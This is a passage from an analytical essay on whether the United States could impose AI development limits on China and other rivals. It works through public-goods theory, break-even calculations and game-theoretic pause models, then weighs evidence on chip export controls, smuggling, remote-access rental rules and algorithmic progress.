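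In August, another spokesperson, Lin Jian, had opposed "forcing countries to take sides" after reports that Washington planned to warn its partners against joining incompatible initiatives. Sajid (2026), in *China says nations free to choose AI models*, also notes that 29 countries had agreed in Shanghai in July to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. According to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* (2026), it soon had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Kazakhstan, which also belongs to Pax Silica. Australia and Singapore discussed AI cooperation with China days after signing the American declaration. A leader that needs such countries to enforce its limits would be asking them to make a choice they are trying to avoid.

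China's stated principles don't fit MIRI's plan very well either. Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026) takes its title from remarks that Mao made earlier in 2026. A council of only the United States and China, each with a veto, would exclude every other country. Beijing might accept that exclusivity more readily as a member, but its public statements give no assurance of that.

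The principle reflects a suspicion that safety is a pretext. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Chinese state media said much the same about the slowdown Amodei proposed in an essay, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The suspicion was plausible, because the essay also called for blocking sales of chipmaking machines to China.

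The general objection is that limits set by a leader preserve its lead. The leader can choose the date, what is measured and the exceptions to suit its own companies. MIRI tries to answer this objection by proposing a common ceiling well below what the United States and China have already reached. The version Scher and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference lists the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. But because existing models could stay in service, American companies would keep the better models they had already trained, and the ceiling would prevent Chinese companies from training models to match them. China would have good reason to ask for access to those American models, or for their retirement.

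Some critics of American dominance think it would also make war more likely. The political scientist James Fearon described one way this can happen in a 1995 article on the causes of war. Suppose China could secure 45 per cent of whatever the two countries are competing over by confronting the United States now, but would lose the equivalent of 10 in the process, leaving it with 35. If it expects an American lead in AI to reduce its share to 25 within a few years, it is better off confronting the United States now. Washington could avert this by promising China at least 35 later, but once it had the lead, nothing would compel it to keep the promise.

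The numbers are invented, and nuclear weapons make the losses from open war far greater than 10. Sabotage, cyberattacks or pressure on Taiwan are more plausible responses than war. The mechanism also depends on a government believing that AI will bring lasting dominance, a claim that supporters of an American lead often make in public.

### What each argument requires

These arguments all bear on imposing limits without a treaty, but they don't all require the same parts of one.

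| Argument | Legal text | Rival's consent | Central body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keohane: institutions can replace a leader | Useful, but informal rules may do | Yes | Shared rules and information, with little central enforcement |
| MIRI: neither power can stop dangerous AI alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wagman: rivals can agree without trust | Agreed warning signs and brakes, in some form | Yes | Optional, if each side can detect breaches itself |
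| China: no exclusive groupings | Not necessarily | Yes | It favours one open to all |
| Critics of dominance: a lasting lead provokes conflict | No | Yes | No |

Consent is the only requirement that appears in every row. Some of these critics would therefore accept limits without a legal text or a central body, but none would accept limits that a leader imposed on China.

Some supporters of cooperation want the rival to take part but would do without a formal agreement. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two governments exchange technical practices without negotiating a deal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi needed only to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangers both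 countries. Such steps are much easier than a treaty, but they set no limits. Two governments can exchange test results without agreeing on what counts as a training run, but they can't enforce a cap on training runs without that definition.

### Pressure and delay

Supporters of a forceful leader can accept that consent is necessary and still say that China won't give it without pressure. Whether they are right depends on whether Beijing prefers an equal slowdown or the present race. In an essay for Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong compare the United States and China to hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will go after the rabbit if he expects the other to abandon the hunt. If this describes AI, China already wants mutual restraint, and the United States has to reassure it with inspections and equal terms. Goldstein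 and Salib think China prefers the race, in which case reassurance would not be enough.

China has publicly rejected a slowdown that came with tighter chip controls, but that is little evidence of how it would respond to one on equal terms. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, told the Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis".

One of MIRI's own examples supports the case for pressure. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, but Japan's aggression alone had not persuaded the Nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek. The truce came only after two of his generals kidnapped him in December 1936 to make him agree. The uneasy alliance that followed helped keep the two sides from full civil war until Japan's defeat.

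In AI, pressure and reassurance undermine each other. Every new chip control lends support to the Chinese warning that safety is a cover for containment. For this reason, Thorbecke wants safety talks kept separate from economic competition. A threat to restrict chips unless China slows down would link the two. China is more likely to consent under such a threat if the United States has already shown that it will accept the same limit.

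Supporters of a leader also worry that negotiation takes too long. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START treaty in 1991. If the computation needed for a given level of capability keeps falling to a third each year, it will fall by a factor of almost 20,000 over nine years. The 16-chip cluster that now needs two years to reach MIRI's ceiling could then train an equally capable model in under an hour. The trend may not last that long, but a ceiling that took nine years to negotiate could be useless by the time it came into force. Even small steps have been slow. According to VOA, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September 2026, and the channel was still not working in mid-November.

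Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the stricter limits later. A dominant state or a group of chip suppliers could also restrict the largest training runs during the talks. Those restrictions would need to bind American companies too and be easy to turn into a joint agreement, or they would give China another reason to stay away from the talks.

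## Whether one state's effort can supply restraint, and whether it pays

Olson assumed that a member willing to make the effort could obtain the good, but one state may be unable to obtain restraint by every AI developer. Supporters of a benevolent leader think one state's effort achieves a lot, while MIRI and others who insist on consent think it achieves little if a rival keeps developing AI. They disagree partly because they have different goods in mind.

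### The sum, the least and the greatest effort

Economists used to assume that the supply of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Jack Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as the lowest stretch of a flood wall determines how much water a town can keep out. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets it, as when many laboratories look for a cure and one finds it.

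Suppose three states put efforts of 6, 4 and 1 into a good.

| Efforts | Sum | Weakest link | Best shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 and 1 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| The first state raises its effort to 9 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| The third state raises its effort to 3 | 13 | 3 | 6 |

However hard the first state works, it adds nothing to a weakest-link good.

Hirshleifer showed that undersupply is worse for best-shot goods, and milder for weakest-link goods, than in the ordinary case. A state that does less than the others for a weakest-link good lowers the level for itself too, so it can't free ride. With a best-shot good, everyone except the top contributor can stop contributing without reducing the supply. Experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported these predictions.

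That is good news for weakest-link goods only if every member wants a reasonable amount of them. Hirshleifer (1985), correcting a diagram in the original article, explained that each member has a maximum it will contribute, however much the others contribute. The group ends up at the lowest of these maximums. If one state that can build dangerous AI wants no limit, the lowest maximum is zero.

The economist Scott Barrett applied the distinction to global problems in a chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Knowing how to make polio vaccines was a best-shot good. An American charity funded the research for Americans, and the whole world now uses the results. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the effort fails if any one country doesn't eliminate it. Protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of every country's cuts.

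### Which kind of good AI safety is

One country can produce safety research for everyone if anyone can copy it, as with the polio vaccine, and that country need not be the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that future breakthroughs in AI testing and safety may just as well come from China, and that both countries would benefit from sharing them. However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries its own risks. Safety research also protects people only if developers use it.

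Keeping every developer under a ceiling is more like eradicating a disease. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, studied chips with built-in devices that could prove how owners use the chips. They argue that most policy goals would require some assurance that all relevant actors worldwide were following the rules. But they think small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably do little harm, because the most powerful models are the main danger. On that view, global restraint depends on the least restrained developer among those able to cross the ceiling.

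AI restraint shares the main difficulty of a weakest-link good but lacks the incentive that helped with smallpox eradication. Barrett explains that when smallpox survived in only one country, that country had a very strong incentive to eliminate it, since it could then stop paying for vaccination. The last country developing forbidden AI would have an incentive to continue, because it would have the most advanced systems to itself.

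The comparison is also stricter than some views of the danger require. MIRI's view is roughly that any developer that crosses the ceiling will cause a catastrophe, which would make one unrestrained developer as bad as five. But if three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If the leader stops, it falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The leader's restraint then reduces the risk even if the other two continue, and it would reduce it more if the leader's own systems were the most dangerous.

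### The leader's break-even condition

Let B be the leader's gain if limits hold everywhere, and p the probability that they do. Let r be what the leader forgoes by restraining itself, and e the cost of enforcing the limits on others. The leader pays r and e whether or not the limits hold, and on the strict weakest-link view it gets B only if they do. Its expected gain is p × B − r − e, so it comes out ahead when

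**p × B > r + e**

Olson's condition assumes in effect that p is 1, with r + e as the full cost.

If B = 60, r = 20 and e = 15, the leader breaks even when p is 35/60, or about 0.58. It gains only if the chance that every rival stays within the limits is higher than that.

If the leader restrains itself and spends nothing on enforcement, it saves 15 but probably gets very little. Suppose it has five rivals, each with a 50 per cent chance of holding back voluntarily. The chance that all five do is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent, so the leader would give up 20 for an expected benefit of about 2.

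Now suppose enforcement raises each rival's chance of staying within the limits to 90 per cent, independently of the others.

| Rivals | Chance that all stay within the limits | Leader's expected net gain | Reliability needed per rival to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 19.0 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 13.6 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.53 | −3.1 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −14.1 | 0.95 |

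The leader barely gains with five rivals and loses with six. The table overstates how well the leader does against larger groups, because it keeps e at 15 regardless of how many rivals the leader has to watch.

Better enforcement can't help if the leader loses too much from restraint itself. If r rises to 50, the leader needs a p of 65/60, which is more than 1, so it would lose even if the limits were certain to hold.

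### How many rivals, and for how long

Few states can reach the frontier of AI today, which favours the leader. A review of Barrett's later book *Why Cooperate?* notes that the world can limit climate change without Monaco or Montenegro, because they emit so little. Most countries are in a similar position with AI. *America First*, a Substack commentary, goes further, claiming that only the United States can produce a frontier model. It adds, as ChinaTalk did, that slowing American companies might slow Chinese developers too, but calls this speculation. The number of rivals will probably grow as dangerous systems take less computing power to build.

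p falls with more years, just as it does with more rivals. If a single rival has a 90 per cent chance of staying within the limits each year, its chance of doing so for five years is 0.59, and for six years 0.53. Two rivals over three years also give 0.53. Having only China to worry about makes a short pause much easier to enforce, but for a limit to last decades, the chance of compliance each year would have to be very close to 100 per cent.

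The assumption that each rival acts independently may be too pessimistic. If all the rivals depend on the same chips, one effective set of controls restrains them all. In the extreme case where they all comply or all break out, p stays at 0.9 no matter how many rivals there are. A rival that makes its own chips has to be counted separately, and China is the most likely to do so.

### What a delay is worth

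The condition so far treats limits that fail after five years as worthless. In fact the leader has gained five years, which researchers may have used to make AI safer. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that time is what efforts to control AI need most. If a temporary limit is worth D to the leader, the condition becomes

**p × B + (1 − p) × D > r + e**

The leader comes out ahead if D is at least about 7 with six rivals, or about 22 with ten. If r is 50, no delay is enough, because a temporary limit can hardly be worth more than a lasting one.

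Barrett's figures on the ozone layer show that a state can gain a great deal from a delay. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what would happen if the United States alone cut ozone-destroying chemicals as the Montreal Protocol required.

| | No controls | United States alone | All parties to the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.2% |
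| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have achieved almost nothing by 2100, but it would still have gained benefits worth 65 times its costs. Delaying the problem was worth more than a third as much as fully solving it.

However, the American cost of protecting the ozone layer was only about 1.5 per cent of the benefit from acting alone. A state leading in AI would be giving up what it may regard as the world's most valuable technology. Ozone loss also does its damage gradually, so each year it is delayed prevents some harm, whereas postponing a single catastrophe helps mainly if people use the time to make it less likely.

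*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) illustrates how much that might matter, using figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its scenario, companies that race through the most dangerous 18 months of AI development have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A regime that makes them prove their systems safe, which the paper represents as a 12-month pause, cuts the chance to 40 per cent. If the starting risk is 25 per cent, the same regime cuts it to 10 per cent. These figures are scenario inputs, not estimates, but they show how D depends on the initial danger, since the pause removes 35 percentage points of risk in the first case and 15 in the second.

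### When a leader would slow down alone

Researchers have used several formal models to study when slowing down is in a competitor's own interest. Most build on a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises. In the 2016 model, competing teams each choose how much care to take. Care slows a team down, and the winner's level of care determines the chance of disaster. Each team therefore cuts safety to improve its chance of winning, which encourages the others to do the same. The model also stipulates that a disaster can't be worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy.

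Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, remove that ceiling on the harm. Two states each choose once between racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing to make their systems safe. C is the harm from losing control, measured against a value of 1 for winning safely. P is the leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When the winner takes everything and the stronger state is fairly sure to win, their formula for when the leader should pause against a racing rival reduces to

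**C > 19.7 × (1 − P) − 1**

The larger the lead, the less the leader has to fear a catastrophe for pausing to make sense. Once the leader has paused, its rival will also pause if C > 5.2 × P − 1.

| Leader's chance of winning | C at which it pauses though its rival races | C at which the rival joins it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.9 | 1.6 |
| 75% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 3.7 |

Suppose P is 90 per cent and both states think losing control would be twice as bad as winning would be good, so that C is 2. If the leader pauses while the rival races, the leader's chance of winning falls to 67 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 per cent to 5. The leader is better off pausing here, even though its pause doesn't produce a global limit.

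The result depends heavily on the model's definition of a pause. In the model, one of the two states still wins the race, so a leader that pauses loses some speed but keeps a good chance of winning the prize. That fits Amodei's six months of safety work much better than it fits a lasting ceiling, under which no state could win the prize. The model also leaves out enforcement, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to make pausing less attractive. Their paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence.

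*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models competitors who react to each other over time. Two firms continually choose how fast to advance their technology, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, and it would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

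Let g be the speed of safety progress as a share of a firm's top speed. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. When both firms slow to the speed of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress still lowers its profits at the full rate β. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these losses are 0.5 and 1.

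If the rate of disaster from racing, suitably averaged, is below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent restraint. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and mutual restraint are stable. Above 1, a leader gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that always races. In one example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down against such a rival gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing, because it loses its lead in exchange for a short period of safety. If the rival instead slowed down on catching up, the leader's restraint would lead to permanent safety, so the leader's decision depends on what it expects the rival to do then.

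This model also connects the two kinds of good. If g rises to 0.8, the thresholds fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so faster safety research makes restraint worthwhile at lower levels of risk. A leader that shares its safety research may therefore make restraint more worthwhile for everyone, including itself.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm that can hide its progress for longer has more to gain from cheating, because it builds a bigger lead before its rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) similarly concludes that a pause between the United States and China holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. Its model puts the critical response time at 6.89 months, but that figure depends on assumed payoffs and is at best a rough guide.

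### When the United States would gain by paying

A government's view of the race affects both sides of the break-even condition. Suppose Washington values winning at 100 and thinks a lasting limit would lower its chance of winning by 50 percentage points. Its r is then 50, and it won't impose limits worth 60 to it. If it also believes the winner would have a 60 per cent chance of losing control of the system, winning is worth having only 40 per cent of the time, and r falls to 20.

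A smaller risk of losing control makes less difference. At 10 per cent, r is still 45, and enforcement adds 15, for a total of 60. Even if the limits were certain to hold, the leader would only break even. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

Fear of losing the race can make limits more attractive. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, describes racers who believe the winner will rule the world, and points out that second place could mean annihilation in a war. Limits that hold everywhere remove that danger, so a government that doubts it will win has a larger B and a smaller r than one that is sure of winning. A government with a large lead therefore gives up less in a short pause but more under a lasting limit.

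Here are the results for different beliefs, with e at 15 and each rival 90 per cent likely to stay within the limits.

| What Washington believes | B | r | Rivals | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk, modest prize, few rivals | 60 | 20 | 2 | 13.6 |
| The same, with many rivals | 60 | 20 | 10 | −14.1 |
| Serious risk, valuable prize | 60 | 50 | 2 | −16.4 |
| Extreme risk, valuable prize | 200 | 50 | 2 | 97.0 |
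| Low risk, modest prize | 6 | 20 | 2 | −30.1 |

The United States is a privileged member, in Olson's sense, in the first and fourth rows. In the first, it has few rivals to restrain and doesn't expect to lose much by stopping. In the fourth, it has ten rivals but thinks the danger is so great that restraint would still leave it slightly better off. A strong enough belief in the risk can make restraint worthwhile even for a state with a valuable lead or many rivals, but having few rivals isn't enough if the state doesn't believe in the risk.

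Washington will favor limits only if it doubts that the winner could control the AI it built. Believing that AI will be enormously powerful isn't enough, because more powerful AI raises the value of winning as well as the possible harm. An administration that expects to win and stay in control will see the limits as a loss, even if China is its only rival and is certain to comply.

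## Whether chip controls hold against evasion, substitution and retaliation

In those examples, Washington's gain from limits depended on an invented 90 per cent chance that each rival would comply. The closest thing to real evidence of how likely rivals are to comply is China's experience under the American chip controls, which began in October 2022.

Chip controls could slow a rival's AI progress or prevent it from ever reaching a certain level of capability. Global AI limits require the second, but most of the evidence is about slowing.

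### How much computing power China has

Researchers usually compare stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing the total speed of the chips by the speed of one Nvidia H100. This measure leaves out memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, used customs records and production data to work out where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 per cent of the computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, breaks Epoch's figures down by year. The American share was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

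The controls probably explain some of the American lead in computing power, but American companies have also spent far more. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for China's. That ratio of about 7.5 to 1 is close to the ratio of computing power since 2022. The American share of computing power therefore can't show by itself how large the controls' effect was. The similar ratios don't rule out an effect either, because Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the best chips.

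Other figures measure ownership rather than location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of those chips are in data centres outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* bases its ownership data on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and gives a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile where a model allows one. The data leave out smuggled chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

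The total for China is very uncertain. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips that China had bought, smuggled, made and rented, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It trusted the answer only to within an order of magnitude. A companion article from ChinaTalk started instead from the work that Chinese AI systems do, and estimated that this needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment:

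**558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million**

The estimates in the two articles agree almost exactly, but the second gives a plausible range of 10 to 30 per cent. The estimate would be 5.6 million at 10 per cent and 1.9 million at 30 per cent, so the agreement is less impressive than it looks.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026), written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. The two estimates may be closer than they seem, because Epoch's is in H100-equivalents and the newest chips are each worth more than one H100.

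Trade statistics give a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $25,000 per H100, the missing $3.2 billion would buy at most 128,000 of them, and fewer if some of the money paid for the servers that hold them. A gap in trade records can have innocent causes, and this one covers a single route. The gap is consistent with an estimate of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, but it can't narrow Epoch's range.

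Whether a leak of this size matters depends on what the controls are for. ChinaTalk estimated in October that the United States had more than 30 million H100-equivalents, so 660,000 smuggled ones barely reduce its lead. But even Epoch's low estimate of 290,000 is almost six times the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Framework would have allowed an entire Tier 2 country. A ceiling that depended on keeping that many chips out of China would already have failed.

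### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also use advanced American chips, apparently legally, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. In October 2023 the United States restricted chip exports to third countries if the chips were "for" a company headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule was not explicit about whether this covered a data centre that rented computing power to such a company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips.

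The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, has now restricted these rentals. News reports date its rule differently because it appeared in stages. The bureau announced it on 15 November 2026 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, and it was published and took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

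The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If they continue without one, they may lose access to future chips. Officials will judge applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use, so applying it will require distinguishing that work from AI training on the same kinds of chips.

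National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores about 15,800:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s**

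At 40 per cent of full speed, 760 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is about a fortieth of the Diffusion Framework's 10^26 line, but more than twice MIRI's proposed ceiling. The threshold covers one data centre or several linked ones, so a company might stay below it by renting from several unlinked data centres. Splitting chips up this way would make a very large training run difficult but would still allow many smaller ones.

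The rule could affect a large part of China's supply. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. It puts their share of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models at about a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. It also cites an analysis suggesting that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle, for six leading models. In April, ChinaTalk had estimated the rented share at more than a third of the total. The drop to a fifth came partly from a new estimation model, so it doesn't show that rentals shrank.

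The law may also be open to challenge. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, since the customer receives no chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it power to regulate such services, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. The bureau now says that the October 2023 rule covered rentals all along. If a court disagreed, Washington would need a new law or another way to put pressure on foreign data centres.

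### Chips made in China

Smuggling and renting both depend on chips designed in the United States. Suppliers would find it harder to stop China from making its own chips, but so far it makes few. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. This suggests that South Korea and the United States, home to the leading memory makers, could strongly influence Huawei's output.

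Huawei's output can rise even as its share falls. Suppose Nvidia's yearly output triples twice, from 100 units in 2026 to 900 in 2028. If Huawei's output drops from 4 to 1 per cent of Nvidia's, it still grows from 4 units to 9. Huawei would be much further behind Nvidia but could supply more than twice as many H100-equivalents a year as in 2026.

Huawei has also begun to build large clusters of its chips. Epoch estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both worked equally efficiently, a training run that took a month in Tennessee would take about 14 months in Horinger. A developer could wait that long for a model it badly wanted, but its competitors would have advanced in the meantime.

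Licensed American chips have done little to fill the gap. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American officials approved 879,868 AI chips for China, out of 3.4 million that chip companies had asked to sell, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026). The approvals included 75,000 Nvidia H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The records list these orders as not shipped, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China.

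Chinese companies had reasons not to buy licensed H200s even if China doesn't have enough chips of its own. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's weaker export models, partly to give domestic suppliers a market. Companies that could rent newer Blackwell chips abroad also had less need for H200s. If the November rule ends those rentals and Chinese companies still don't buy licensed chips, that will be much better evidence that they can do without them.

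### Why a fixed ceiling weakens

A fixed ceiling on training compute weakens faster when algorithms improve faster. Over two years, the compute needed for a given capability falls ninefold if it falls threefold each year, and 36-fold if it falls sixfold each year.

The rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given performance is poorly known. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), or a yearly gain of about 2.8-fold (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold). MIRI's draft treaty of 2025 assumes about threefold. Some forecasters expect faster progress as AI systems take over more of the research, and sixfold is a reasonable figure for that case.

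The table starts with a system that takes 10^26 operations to train and shows how many H100s, running at 40 per cent of full speed, could train an equally capable one in 90 days.

| | 1.8-fold yearly gain | Threefold | Sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| After one year | 17,800 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| After two years | 9,800 | 3,600 | 900 |
| After three years | 5,400 | 1,200 | 150 |

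In the sixfold column, a cluster small enough to escape the November rental rule could do the job in a little over two years. In the slowest column, the job would still take thousands of chips after three years. Governments could lower the ceiling each year to keep up, but they would then have to find and inspect smaller and smaller clusters, and more developers and countries would be able to cross the line.

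Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than the table suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested past improvements one at a time and found that many of the measured gains came from methods that help mainly at large scale. They concluded that progress for small models had been far slower than researchers assumed. If that continues, a low ceiling would hold longer than a high one, which is a point in favour of MIRI's approach.

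Algorithmic progress weakens chip controls much less when they only aim to keep a rival behind. If the same improvements reach both countries, the one with 16 times as many chips is still ahead, though both can now build more dangerous systems.

### How far behind Chinese models are

*China’s AI runs on American chips*, by the British careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which focuses on global problems, reports that the best Chinese models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. It also puts American computing power at about 16 times China's. Epoch's ratio, based on where chips have gone since 2022, is smaller, at 72 to 10.

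A simple calculation shows why such a large advantage buys so little time. Worldwide AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If better algorithms add a threefold gain, developers' effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. A country with a sixteenth as much would reach the leader's present position after

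**log 16 ÷ log (3.3 × 3) ≈ 1.2 years,**

or between 14 and 15 months. With a sixfold algorithmic gain, it would take about 11 months. As Heffernan relays, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the lead at about 13 months and thinks Chinese developers recover about half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, though American companies can try to block the accounts that developers use for it.

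The same arithmetic suggests that tighter controls have diminishing returns. Doubling the American advantage to 32-fold would add less than four months at the threefold rate. If China lost a third of its most useful computing power when the rentals ended, it would fall only about two months further behind. The title of ChinaTalk's article on the rule puts the gain at six months. By this formula, a gain that large would require leaving China with less than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had. The rule might do that if it also stopped Chinese companies from renting more each year, but a one-off cut would not.

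The measured lag also depends on the test. In March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. But a joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was well below the newest American models in cyber capabilities. The gap in cyber capabilities matters more for safety, even if people may be content with either country's models for everyday questions.

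Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models' weights, so anyone can download them. The lag of about six months is therefore roughly how long a capability stays with the few American companies that first develop it. To impose a lasting limit on capabilities, a chip supplier would have to stop the first developer from exceeding it, because once the weights are public, running the model takes far less computing power than training it did.

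### The difference between slower and capped

The controls have never capped Chinese AI at a level that would matter for safety. ChinaTalk's April figure puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Two per cent of that supply could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 52 days, if a developer could connect the chips efficiently. The estimates are poor, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were only a tenth as large. The same run would then need 20 per cent of the supply, which a determined government could still assemble.

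A cap would also need much tighter control over new chips. Suppose China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents and retires a fifth of them each year. To keep the total from growing, suppliers would have to limit what China bought, smuggled, made or newly rented to a combined 560,000 a year. Smugglers reportedly brought in 450,000 chips over two years, and that rate would use up at least 40 per cent of the annual allowance. A slowdown would be much easier to achieve, since China would only have to add chips more slowly than it would have without the controls.

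Even if chip controls stopped China's total computing power from growing, they would not hold down its AI capability for long. Holding down capability would also require inspectors in China's data centres, who could enter only with Beijing's permission.

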